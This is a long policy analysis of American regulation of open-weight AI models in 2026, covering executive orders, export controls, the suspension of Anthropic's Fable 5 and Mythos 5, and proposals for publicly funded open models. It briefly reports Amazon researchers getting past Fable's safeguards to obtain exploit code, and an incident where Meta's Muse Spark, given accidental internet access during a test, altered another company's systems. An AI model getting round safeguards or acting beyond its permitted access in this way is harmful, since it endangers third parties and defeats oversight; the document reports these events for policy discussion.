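Amodei writes that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he calls those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wants mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before they are released. The tests would cover cyber, biological and alignment risks (an alignment risk is that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend). He speaks favourably of industry proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities. He does not specify who would run the tests, what result would stop a release or how capable a model must be to require testing.

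Anthropic would also gain commercially from a strict rule. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) notes that companies with closed models stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones. It reports that critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, say this could become regulatory capture, in which large companies use safety rules to keep out competitors.

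An open model is more likely to fail the same test than an equally capable closed one. The closed model can pass with the help of filters on its developer's servers, whereas the open model has to be safe after an attacker has removed every safeguard. This difference comes from how the models work, not from any unfairness in the test, but it still favours companies like Anthropic.

Other proposals would give the reviewer more choices than yes or no. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) reject the simple division into open and closed models and argue that existing governance is not equipped for the risks of open ones. One alternative is tiered release, in which a model would pass through stages like those Thinking Machines plans for its own models, with officials deciding when it moved up. But every stage before the last is closed access, so if officials never approved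 the last one, they would have banned open weights without announcing it.

The Washington Post reported an idea that would make the outcome of a public check more predictable. The government would clear American open-weight models for release if they were no more capable than the best Chinese open ones. This rule is based on marginal risk, since an American model should add little danger if attackers can already download an equally capable Chinese one. OpenAI reasoned similarly about gpt-oss.

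A ceiling of this kind would let Chinese companies set the limit for American ones. If a Chinese developer published a much more dangerous model, the limit would rise without any American official having decided that the new level was acceptable. If Chinese developers stopped publishing, the limit would stay where it was. American open models could match the best Chinese ones but never pass them, although the White House's stated goal is to have the "leading" open models. The government would also need a separate limit for each danger, because a model might be weaker than its Chinese rival at hacking but stronger at biology, and it would have to compare the models after hostile fine-tuning. The rule looks more sensible as a way to decide which models get quick approval and which need full tests than as a ban on anything above the ceiling.

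Other proposals would extend the check to foreign models by controlling their access to American customers. Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* responds to Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, publishing the weights 11 days later. Kimi K3 scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a far lower price than comparable American models. The commentary proposes allowing any model into the US market, including open Chinese models, if it passes tests for cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control.

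A separate Just Security commentary calls for common standards that measure how easily an attacker can bypass a model's safeguards or take over an agent built on it, and whether the model contains hidden backdoors. It predicts that no current Chinese model would come close to passing. It also notes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, can already publish such standards but cannot make them binding.

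### The June executive order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, and it appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It creates a review in several steps:

- The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides how strong a model's cyber capabilities must be for it to count as a "covered frontier model". The tests behind this decision are classified.
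- A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies.
- If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
- The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as operators of critical infrastructure can prepare early.

The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, so the public may wait longer. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the period was originally 90 days, until companies lobbied against it. According to Just Security, Trump had withdrawn a draft in May, hours before a signing ceremony, over concerns that it might slow American companies in their race with China.

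The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for publishing a model. A Just Security analysis argues that the president could not have imposed one without existing statutory authority or a new law from Congress, and that courts would quickly stop an attempt. A binding check on open weights would therefore probably need a new statute, and a ban on publication would also raise First Amendment questions.

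The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies several ways dangerous models could escape a voluntary review. A major developer might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days might be too short to find the problem. It adds that a government store of sensitive model details would attract attackers. The order also tests only for cyber capabilities. A model that was mediocre at hacking but very helpful to someone making a pathogen would not be covered, so the order offers no protection against a biological attack, the risk that worries Amodei most.

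### The August framework and the exemption for open models

The order does not mention open weights. The exemption came with the framework agencies wrote to carry out the order. Officials met the 1 August deadline, but Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it.

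After officials met technology executives on 4 August, people familiar with the matter said that only makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking and cybersecurity abilities would have to submit them for government review, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026). They thought the strongest models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would probably qualify, while SpaceX and Meta might not have to take part. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) and *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) also report the exemption for open models. According to *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (Axios, 2026), the framework contains an explicit statement that nothing in it restricts open models once developers have released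 them.

The White House has published no full explanation, but reporters and analysts have offered several. Ramkumar describes the exemption as part of an effort to make AI safe without slowing innovation. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, partly credits a campaign by Nvidia and the newly formed Little Tech Association against suggestions that the administration might restrict Chinese open models. He thinks they won more than they needed. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition.

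Axios also reports a more practical reason. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said the framework was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. An unnamed source said it relies on companies wanting good relations with Washington, which China doesn't care about. This explains why the framework leaves out Chinese models, but not why it leaves out open models from American companies, which have as much reason to cooperate as competitors with closed models.

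MacCarthy gives the example of Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1. During a cybersecurity test, an outside tester's configuration error let the model reach the internet, and it altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2. MacCarthy argues that giving the new version away shouldn't exempt it from tests. He could have strengthened his argument by adding that Meta can switch off a closed model that misbehaves but can't switch off copies of an open one. If officials can review only some models before release, they should start with those that can't be withdrawn afterward.

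One could reasonably reply that most open models need less attention because they are less capable than the best closed ones. This supports a capability threshold that applies to everyone, which the order already provides for. A weak open model would fall below that threshold and need no special exemption.

It is hard to tell whether the exemption has changed since August. Before the framework was complete, a senior official had left open the possibility of further action on open models, according to Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026). CBS News reported on 10 September that the White House had not released the framework. On 13 October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was still unpublished and that outsiders could not determine which models it covered. Nothing public by then showed that the administration had ended the exemption.

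### What export controls can reach

While a developer keeps its weights private, the government could also use export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says that giving a foreigner access to the weights themselves probably counts as releasing technology, which may require a licence.

Publication removes most of that power. The export rules exempt software that is already widely available, and a foreign user who has the file needs no help from its developer. The Biden administration created a control category for model weights but excluded published ones, and the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025. An earlier Just Security commentary argues that controls on open models would destroy open access by requiring developers to check their users' identities, and would do little about misuse inside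 the United States.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model is published if they are applied at the right "chokepoints". MacCarthy identifies some possible chokepoints, though for a domestic ban rather than an export rule. Most people get open models from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all of those companies are subject to American law. He answers the objection that only criminals would then have the banned models by saying that governments outlaw guns and child abuse images despite the same problem.

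A ban would work better for large models than for small ones that run on a laptop. Kimi K3's weights would fill about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte per parameter, so few people could run it without a data centre. A ban would also miss servers in countries that did not cooperate, which MacCarthy regards as the real enforcement problem. He hopes China and the United States can work together on narrow dangers such as biological weapons, as they already do against online scams.

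Amodei objects to bans on American companies' use of Chinese models for a different reason. He argues that such a ban would protect AI companies from competition without stopping an attack, because terrorists and criminals are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He would instead keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, which slows the training of powerful models before there are any weights to publish. Axios reports that the administration considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. It also considered using the Entity List, which can cut a foreign company off from American business unless it has a licence. By August the administration had not settled on an approach.

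### The order against Mythos 5 and Fable 5

The government's most forceful intervention so far concerned two closed models. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners in computer security. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards. Three days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to deny both models to all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complains that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern.

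The concern came from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company repeated the work with other models, several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could write the same exploit code, including its own Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7. If so, getting round Fable's safeguards in this way added almost no risk beyond what other models already posed.

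This account comes from a company with a great deal of money at stake, but the government's later actions fit it fairly well. On 26 June it allowed a set of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also stopped more harmless coding requests. According to Bove (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that the government had spent the two weeks making sure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. A comparison with existing models before 12 June, rather than after, might have made the shutdown unnecessary, although Lutnick's account makes the episode sound like a successful negotiation.

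The legal basis was also weak. The *Harvard Law Review* essay explains that Commerce relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in specific countries, such as Russia and China, but applied the order to all foreigners. It also argues that answering a user's questions may not count as an export, since the user never receives the weights or code. Commerce could reply that foreign companies use such answers for distillation, but under its own rules, potential access to technology does not count as a release. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June.

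If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June, an order on 12 June would have achieved very little, because people around the world would already have had copies. With closed models, the government can act late, make a mistake and correct it within three weeks. A check on open weights has to be right before the release, which requires better tests and clearer criteria than Commerce used in June.

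### GPT-5.6 and the secret rules

OpenAI met less dramatic pressure two weeks later. On 26 June it announced GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, offered it only to a small group of partners, which Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes as vetted by the federal government. Sam Altman said OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day and called the change "bad news". The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* cites a report that the administration permitted a broad launch on 8 July, so the government delayed the model by at least 12 days.

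The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the review is voluntary in name only. Commerce had just disabled a competitor's products, so OpenAI had good reason to agree to whatever officials asked. Ramkumar similarly reports that industry executives thought bypassing the review was risky. In practice, closed developers already face something close to the public check that supporters want, but no law specifies when officials may refuse or how a company can appeal.

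Most companies also cannot read the rules. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted the White House to publish the framework. The large companies had seen it, while open-source developers had largely been left out. Some secrecy is defensible, since a public list of hacking tests would help developers train their models to pass them and might give attackers ideas. But officials could keep the test questions classified and still publish which models need a review, who decides, how long it takes and what happens after a failure.

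### What critics and defenders conclude

Some critics think the events of June confirm that a government shouldn't have this power at all. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, warned that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it. It prefers that developers voluntarily share strong new models with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing centre, a few weeks before release. The Center for American Progress distrusts the present administration for similar reasons. It imagines officials secretly choosing the Republican National Committee, but not its Democratic counterpart, as a trusted partner before an election.

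Other critics worry about competition. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, told Axios that American AI has improved so quickly because laboratories keep overtaking one another. If the government delays each release, it could slow that cycle while Chinese companies carry on. R Street Institute's *Model Panic* notes that the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai) released its open GLM 5.2 on 13 June, the day after Commerce acted against Fable. R Street says the model came within one percentage point of leading American models at about a fifth of the price. Users who lost Fable could switch to GLM 5.2, whose release American officials had no power to delay.

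Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, objects more to the unpredictability of government control than to the control itself. The European Union had negotiated for weeks to get access to Mythos, then lost it within days because of the order. Chatham House argues that shutting out allies and their AI safety institutes leaves governments with less evidence about what the models can do. It also notes that blocking a model just before release does not slow development.

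Many supporters of a public check accept most of these criticisms but want better rules instead of no check. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the June order the worst version of a licensing system because it was arbitrary and came after the launch. On the day it lost its models, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent and fair process set out in law. The Center for American Progress would let the executive temporarily restrict a model, including an open-weight one, but only with public disclosure, court review and perhaps a power for Congress to overrule the decision. The Just Security commentary on the executive order considers the NSA's tests a solid foundation and criticises the administration mainly for refusing to make the review binding.

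The record supports this second group on one point in particular. In June, officials had no agreed way to judge how serious a flaw in a model's safeguards was, and Anthropic concedes that the industry had none either. Anthropic has since proposed a scale, drafted with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, based on how far a technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it requires and how easily others could find it. Such a scale would have helped with Fable, but it would be less useful for open weights, because anyone can remove the safeguards and the reviewer needs to know what the model can do without them.

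The critics' fear of political abuse is harder to answer. Court review and disclosure would make it easier to challenge a corrupt refusal, but a lawsuit takes months, and a model may lose its lead over rivals within six months. An official could therefore do a company lasting damage even if a court later overturned the refusal. A short deadline, after which the developer may publish unless officials have given written reasons for refusing, would limit that damage, but it would let a dangerous model through if the reviewers were slow.

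### What a veto cannot supply

A public check can also discourage releases that reviewers would have approved. If preparing for the review and waiting for the result would cost a developer more than it would gain by publishing a model, it would keep the model closed, and the reviewers would have no refusal to record. Large companies can absorb these costs more easily than startups and universities, though some industry proposals would spare many of the latter by exempting less capable models.

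Even a free and instant review would leave the developer in Case 1 with no reason to publish. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes an incentive. It argues that developers choose Chinese models partly because American open releases are voluntary, one-off and impossible to plan around, and that the leading American laboratories do not publish even their older models. Those laboratories want antitrust protection so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. The institute proposes granting it only to laboratories that promise to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model passes an independent risk evaluation.

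In that bargain, the evaluation serves as a public check, but the promise of antitrust protection is what leads laboratories to release their models. A laboratory that valued keeping its models closed more than that protection could decline, and no evaluator could make it publish them.

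## The case for giving a public body the duty to deliver open models

If a laboratory turned down the Manhattan Institute's bargain, nobody would have the job of finding an open model elsewhere unless the government had assigned an owner. Supporters of assigning one can argue that companies left to themselves publish too little, that a national goal needs someone responsible for meeting it, and that a public body can make promises companies cannot. Many people who want more American open models accept the first point, but the best-known proposals call for money or political support rather than an owner.

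### Why companies publish too little

Anyone can use published weights without paying, and one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Economists call a product with both features a public good. They expect companies to supply too little of such goods, because a company that makes one pays the whole cost and collects only part of the benefit. In Case 1, this led a developer to withhold a useful model altogether, and it can also lead a developer to publish late.

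Suppose a closed model earns its developer $20 million in its first month, and competition reduces that profit by $1 million each month. Publishing the weights would end this income but bring the developer other benefits, such as easier recruitment, worth $5 million a month. The developer does best by waiting 15 months, until the monthly profit has fallen to $5 million. Suppose also that open weights would be worth $40 million to everyone else in the first month, and $2 million less each month as the model ages. By the time the developer publishes, other people have missed $390 million of a possible $420 million in benefits, whereas publishing immediately would have cost the developer $120 million.

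These figures are invented and leave out any harm from the release. The same reasoning explains why developers prefer to give away their weaker models. Fewer customers pay for those, so the developer loses less.

Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, has warned since 2025 that companies may not keep releasing open models. In *What comes next with open models*, he writes that "very few businesses have a real monetary reason to build open models", and attributes most of the work to hope, principle or generosity. Nvidia is an exception, since free models create demand for its chips. But Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium* gives three reasons why even Nvidia might pull back: its models could start to compete with its largest customers, rival chips could reduce the profits that pay for the models, or Nvidia could build a model so good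 that it decided not to release it. Lambert expects more companies to publish small, adaptable models and fewer to publish fully open ones near the frontier, where training is starting to cost billions of dollars.

Open-source software has survived without much of this money because programmers can donate their time. Artzi (2026) points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that training a model also takes expensive hardware and electricity, which volunteers cannot donate. He adds that if open developers have relied on distillation, training their models on the outputs of closed ones, then closed companies have already paid part of the development cost. Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, acknowledges that academics like him favour open models partly because their research depends on them. The same is true of Lambert.

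American companies are still releasing open models, which weakens the most pessimistic version of the argument. An Interconnects podcast from December 2026 discusses Amazon's Ergo, Nvidia's Nemotron 4 Super and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, all announced within the previous few weeks. But strong models can still be in short supply even when releases are steady. Lambert called Inkling 2 Small the best Western open-weight model in a while, yet placed it far behind the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro.

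### A goal that nobody has to meet

Much of Washington now wants more American open models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that developing more open-source AI at home was key to countering China (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). Hedlin wants the government to make safer open-weight models a national priority. Legislators have advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, 2026, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI*).

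A joint congressional report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) in November found that the country lacks a competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance the market demands. Its first group of recommendations is headed "Build the American Alternative". The chairmen compare Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Removing it later cost taxpayers billions. The comparison suggests that warnings do little when buyers have no good substitute. A bill that promotes American models will also do little unless somebody builds good ones.

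None of these statements makes anyone responsible for building American open models. If those models still trail in two years, Congress could question Bessent or NTIA, but the Treasury doesn't train models, and the Action Plan asks NTIA only to promote the use of open models among smaller businesses. Without an owner, the goal also has no deadline and no budget that Congress can compare with results.

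The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy*, published in August 2026, shows how easily a government can overlook the goal of delivering open models. AI is one of its 14 critical technology areas, and under AI it lists foundation models, the large general-purpose models that open developers also build, but it never mentions open weights. According to The Next Web, Patrick Tucker of Nextgov first noticed the omission and called it a huge oversight. The strategy does warn that its lists "are not meant to be comprehensive".

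Adding open weights to the list would still leave no single agency responsible for them. The strategy gives "relevant departments and agencies" the task of maintaining American leadership in every listed area. Several agencies would therefore share a general instruction, and each could reasonably expect another to act on it.

A duty to deliver would also change how officials weigh a release. In an earlier example, an official felt half of any harm but only a twentieth of the benefit, and so blocked a model with a benefit of 100 and an expected harm of 30. If that official could lose their job for failing to deliver, they might feel a fifth of the benefit instead. They would then weigh a felt benefit of 20 against a felt harm of 15, and publish. The same official would still withhold the model in Case 2, where they would weigh a felt benefit of 8 against a felt harm of 50. The pressure to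 publish could become too strong, because a missed deadline is obvious at once, while harm from a release may appear after the official has moved on. That is a good reason to let a separate body stop the owner's releases.

Supporters of open models also want someone to advocate for those models. In July 2026, when the White House was reportedly discussing new rules, Interconnects wrote that open models "lack the central economic champion" to explain the harm restrictions would do. In November, *Open-source AI without Jensen* (Lambert, 2026) argued that open models need someone who will "pick up the phone" in a crisis, and named the heads of Meta, Amazon and Microsoft as the most likely candidates. An owner inside government could fill that role without having a cloud business to protect.

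### Promises that people can plan around

People who build on an open model care about the next version as well as the current one. Suppose a hospital can spend $3 million adapting its software to an American open model, and the investment will return $5 million if improved versions arrive on time and nothing if they don't. The hospital should go ahead only if it thinks the chance of timely releases is above 60%. At 90%, it can expect to gain $1.5 million, and at 50% it can expect to lose $500,000, even though today's model is the same in both cases.

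A company's promise to release model weights is hard to rely on for several years because its interests change. A developer has the most reason to publish when it needs users and recruits, and the least once its model is good enough to sell. Meta has changed course in ways that nobody outside the company could have planned around. Its Llama models were the main basis for open research in 2023 and 2024, but it then shifted its attention elsewhere. By October 2026, an essay on Meta in Interconnects (2026) had the subtitle "US open weights are back!"

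A public body with no product to sell would have less reason to change its mind about publishing, but it could still run out of money. Congress usually votes funds a year at a time, and a new president may have different priorities. Interconnects reports that even the funding of the National AI Research Resource, the shared computing pilot, was in doubt in late 2024. An owner's release schedule would be credible only if Congress funded it several years ahead. Congress would also have to let the owner refuse a release on safety grounds and explain why, since an unconditional promise to publish would cover dangerous models too.

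### The ATOM Project

Lambert began his own campaign on 4 July 2025 as the American DeepSeek Project, named after the Chinese developer. Price (2025), in *Nathan Lambert’s ATOM Project Seeks American Open Source AI Models*, quotes the project's aim of producing, within two years, a fully open American model as good as the frontier models then available to the public. A month later, Lambert relaunched it as the ATOM Project, short for American Truly Open Models.

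Interconnects' *Towards American Truly Open Models* contains the project's full argument. It claims that America had come to depend on Meta as its one champion of open models, while at least five Chinese laboratories were publishing models as good as or better than the best American ones. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, later found that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in adoption that summer. The project's main concern is research. Training models on problems whose answers a computer can check was then one of the field's most active topics, and much of that work used Alibaba's Qwen models. American scientists were studying systems whose makers they could not question and whose training data they had never seen. The project therefore prefers releases that include data, code and intermediate versions as well as weights.

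Lambert said that "a lot of it is a coordination problem", according to a Washington Post report reproduced in Slashdot's *Initiative Seeks AI Lab to Build 'American Truly Open Models' (ATOM)*. His later idea of splitting the cost among as many as 50 companies illustrates the problem. Suppose a model costs $1 billion and each of 50 companies would gain $40 million from having it. Together they would gain $2 billion, but none would pay for the model alone. If all 50 share the cost equally, each pays $20 million and gains $20 million net. But a company that stays out would gain the full $40 million, because it can download the finished model for free. If enough companies reason this way, nobody builds the model.

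Lambert would encourage companies to join by offering them early access or a say in the sizes of the models. Governments have long used another solution, taxing everyone and paying for the shared good directly. The ATOM Project neither rules this out nor chooses it. It calls for at least one laboratory with more than 10,000 leading chips, and preferably several, to deliver frontier open models within 6 to 12 months. It opposes spreading the same resources over many small projects, because none of them could then train a leading model.

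The project also wants funders to attach a "directive to release the models openly", the closest it comes to giving an owner a duty. It doesn't say who would issue the directive, who could suspend it if a finished model proved dangerous, or who would be accountable if the laboratory missed its deadline. It mentions companies, philanthropies and government agencies as possible funders, and its website adds new public-private partnerships like those behind other national infrastructure. Finally, it urges each of these groups to ask whether it is doing enough. That is a weak remedy for a coordination problem, in which each group can wait for the others to act. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, signed in support, but this did not commit OpenAI to publishing anything.

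Lambert has since moved further from a public solution. He doubted that the government could build an open rival to the best closed models through something like the Manhattan Project in Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, a conversation recorded in March 2026. He said he "wouldn't advocate for it." His consortium essay the following month relied on companies. His account of the problem still supports an assigned owner better than his solution does, because a consortium can break up whenever its members decide to let others pay.

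### Calls for money and calls for an owner

In September 2026 the Open Forum for AI, a university-led group headed by Carnegie Mellon, published a statement that America needs more open models. Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* (2026) quotes the statement's call for more "focus, investment, and collaboration" and for an approach that "moves beyond the status quo". The quoted passage proposes bringing together new partners from industry, academia and government, but does not name anyone to lead them. The table compares the statement with other proposals.

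| Proposal | What it asks for | Who would have to deliver models |
|---|---|---|
| ATOM Project (Interconnects) | Concentrated computing power, with an instruction to publish | Laboratories yet to be chosen |
| Lambert's consortium (Interconnects) | Companies that share the cost of training | The consortium |
| Open Forum for AI, as quoted by the Open Source Initiative | Focus, investment and collaboration | Nobody named |
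| The Action Plan of 2025 | A supportive environment | Nobody; developers choose |
| Manhattan Institute | Antitrust protection in return for scheduled releases | Laboratories that accept the bargain |
| Wilson Center | No licensing regime or bans | Nobody; developers choose |

None of these proposals would make a public body responsible for delivering open models. The first three seek money or cooperation, the Manhattan Institute proposes a legal benefit for companies that volunteer, and the Wilson Center wants the government to avoid harmful rules. Brookings also warns against rules that would penalise open weights. Avoiding such rules would protect developers who are already willing to release weights, but it would not increase how many are willing.

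The case for an owner therefore combines arguments that people mostly made for other purposes. It may still be right, but it has had less scrutiny than the case for developer discretion or a public check, and few of its supporters have had to defend a budget or an organisational structure. Some of the objections below also come from people who were addressing a slightly different question.

### Displacing private releases

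A free public model could drive out private ones. Some start-ups hope to make money from open models by fine-tuning them for customers or installing them on customers' own machines. Investors may hesitate to back companies that must compete with the government. If a public model worth 100 to the country led two companies to cancel models worth 30 each, the country would gain only 40. The owner would also compete with private companies for staff and chips. Lambert reports that start-ups that run models for customers already struggle to buy enough chips because Anthropic and OpenAI take so many.

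The White House strategy has a sensible rule for limiting this damage. It tells agencies to spend where they can "complement rather than compete with private sector investment", and to carry more of the burden where companies would profit too little from meeting a critical security need. If Lambert is right about which models companies will publish, an owner could follow this rule by building large models near the frontier and leaving small ones to the market. Start-ups, including some that had feared competing with the public model, could then adapt it and sell the result.

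The rule is harder to follow at the frontier. Lambert and Dean Ball, who worked on the Action Plan, worry about a world where models become interchangeable commodities. Ball calls it "really bleak", and Lambert doubts that AI could sustain itself economically if everything were open. An owner that gave away a model equal to the best closed ones would cut into the sales that pay for closed research. Staying several months behind would leave closed developers a market for their newest models, but would give the public less. Supporters of an owner have to accept some of that lag to keep private investment.

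### Political control of the model

A body that depends on politicians for its money may come under pressure to build models that flatter them. The Action Plan calls for models "founded on American values" but doesn't define those values, so each administration could supply its own definition. Lambert thought in 2025 that official tests of models' values would quickly get caught up in arguments about "woke AI". The First Amendment would protect a federal body's models less than it protects private developers, because those models might count as government speech, and US courts generally let the government choose what it says.

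Ball spoke to Lambert just after the Department of War had moved to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, a step they both opposed. He expects governments to want control of advanced AI for legitimate security reasons and out of a desire for power, and he values open weights as an "insurance policy" against that control. He said that nationalising the leading laboratories could be among the most tyrannical things to happen in the country. A government-assigned owner that trained or bought its own models would not seize anything from anyone, but on Ball's view it would still be strange to rely on the government for protection against government control.

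The best reply draws on Ball's own account, in which officials and civil society groups abroad distrust closed American models because they fear an American president could have them switched off during a dispute. Nobody can switch off an open model that people have already downloaded, whoever paid for it. Users who dislike its political slant can also retrain it or choose another model. A government that publishes weights gives up control over them, so an open public model is a weaker tool for control than a closed one.

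This reply works less well for bias that users never notice. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary tests miss, and the same could happen with a model from an American agency. Retraining also takes skill, and most people will use whatever version they find. Publishing the training data and code, as the ATOM Project wants, would let outsiders look for deliberate slanting. An independent board could also help, but the strongest protection is probably a supply of private models people can use instead. A government that owned one model and restricted all others would be much more dangerous than one that added a model to a crowded market.

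### One budget to cut

A single owner is easier to defund or capture than a dozen companies. Congress could end the programme by deleting a budget line. Closed laboratories could lobby to keep the owner's models weak, and chip makers could lobby to make them need more chips. The industry letter hosted by Microsoft argues that competition among many builders keeps the gains from AI from being "concentrated in a few hands". The ATOM Project also recommends several laboratories rather than one, partly so that a failed training run at one of them doesn't leave the country with nothing.

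But private support for open models is already concentrated. Lambert's November essay calls Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the movement's most important patron. It reports that Huang had resigned and predicts that much of Nvidia's funding will dry up. Huang's position is unclear, since EconoTimes' *Nvidia CEO Huang Calls for Support of Open-Source AI Models* still called him chief executive on 2 December. The article reported that he had praised open models to lawmakers at a private session. Either way, a movement that one executive's departure can throw into crisis is less resilient than supporters of having many developers claim.

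Companies also don't have to explain themselves when they withdraw. Congress would at least have to vote to defund an owner, and users could know about the vote in advance. The objection is decisive against making an owner the country's only source of open models, but much weaker against adding an owner alongside the developers who already publish, provided the public model doesn't displace too many of theirs.

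### Paying developers instead

The government could try to get the same models by paying developers to publish them instead of creating an owner. In the earlier timing example, a payment of slightly more than $120 million would persuade the company to release its weights on the first day, and the country would not have to build a laboratory. Cheaper computing power could also help. Many supporters of open models seem to mean something like this when they ask for investment.

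Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis and signed the ATOM Project's appeal, doubts that money is enough. When asked on a podcast, in an exchange Lambert quotes, why nobody had simply spent a few billion dollars on a better open model than China's, he replied, "It's not money, it's talent". Most of the best researchers work for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta, and he thought the rest were scattered among a hundred start-ups. He added that Google DeepMind, Meta and the makers of Grok had regularly fallen behind Chinese laboratories despite spending more.

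His point counts against an assigned owner at least as much as against a subsidy, because a public body that paid ordinary federal salaries would struggle to recruit those researchers. It is, however, a reason to pay for finished models rather than for effort. The $120 million payment works because the company already has a model worth publishing, whereas a grant to a weaker laboratory might produce nothing useful.

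Even when the government pays only for finished models, somebody still has to choose which model is worth buying, judge whether it is safe to publish, and check that the developer has delivered the promised weights rather than a weaker version. If no company accepts the offer, somebody has to raise the price or find another supplier. A grant agency can do its job properly by awarding money fairly and auditing how recipients spend it, even if no model is produced. A public owner could use the same grants and contracts, but it would have to explain to Congress why the country had no model.

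## Have developers supplied the open models a country needs?

A public owner of open models is worth funding only if developers do not supply all the open models the country needs. American companies have published several open models since August 2025, and Chinese companies have published stronger ones. Whether these models meet the country's needs depends on what those needs are, which the Action Plan does not specify.

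### What would count as enough

Most of what supporters want comes down to four conditions:

- the model can do work that would otherwise need a closed one;
- a better version arrives before the old one is obsolete, and users can plan on it;
- the licence lets anyone use and change the model, including for profit;
- at least one developer under the country's own laws provides all of this.

The same family of models has to meet all four requirements, because a hospital can't combine the capability of a Chinese model with the American origin of another.

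Users differ in how much capability they need. In a survey of 1,411 developers in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), only 17% named poor performance as a challenge with open models, while 27% named computing costs and 26% named security or compliance. So the open models of 2026 are probably good enough for much ordinary business software. Scientists who study the newest training methods need models closer to the frontier, as do security teams facing attackers who use the newest models.

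The licence condition is easy to meet if it only requires permissive terms. OpenAI's gpt-oss models carry no significant restrictions, and DeepSeek and Z.ai publish models under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. Hardly any developer meets the Open Source Initiative's stricter definition, which also requires information about training data. Mozilla checked 16 notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included the required information. A bank can use a model without it, but a researcher who wants to know why the model behaves as it does may need it.

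### Who builds on whose models

The most detailed evidence on adoption comes from an April 2026 study by Lambert and Brand, which grew out of the ATOM Project's campaign for American open models. They tracked about 1,500 language models published since ChatGPT, excluding image generators and other specialised systems, and assigned each to a region by its developer's headquarters. They measured adoption in three ways.

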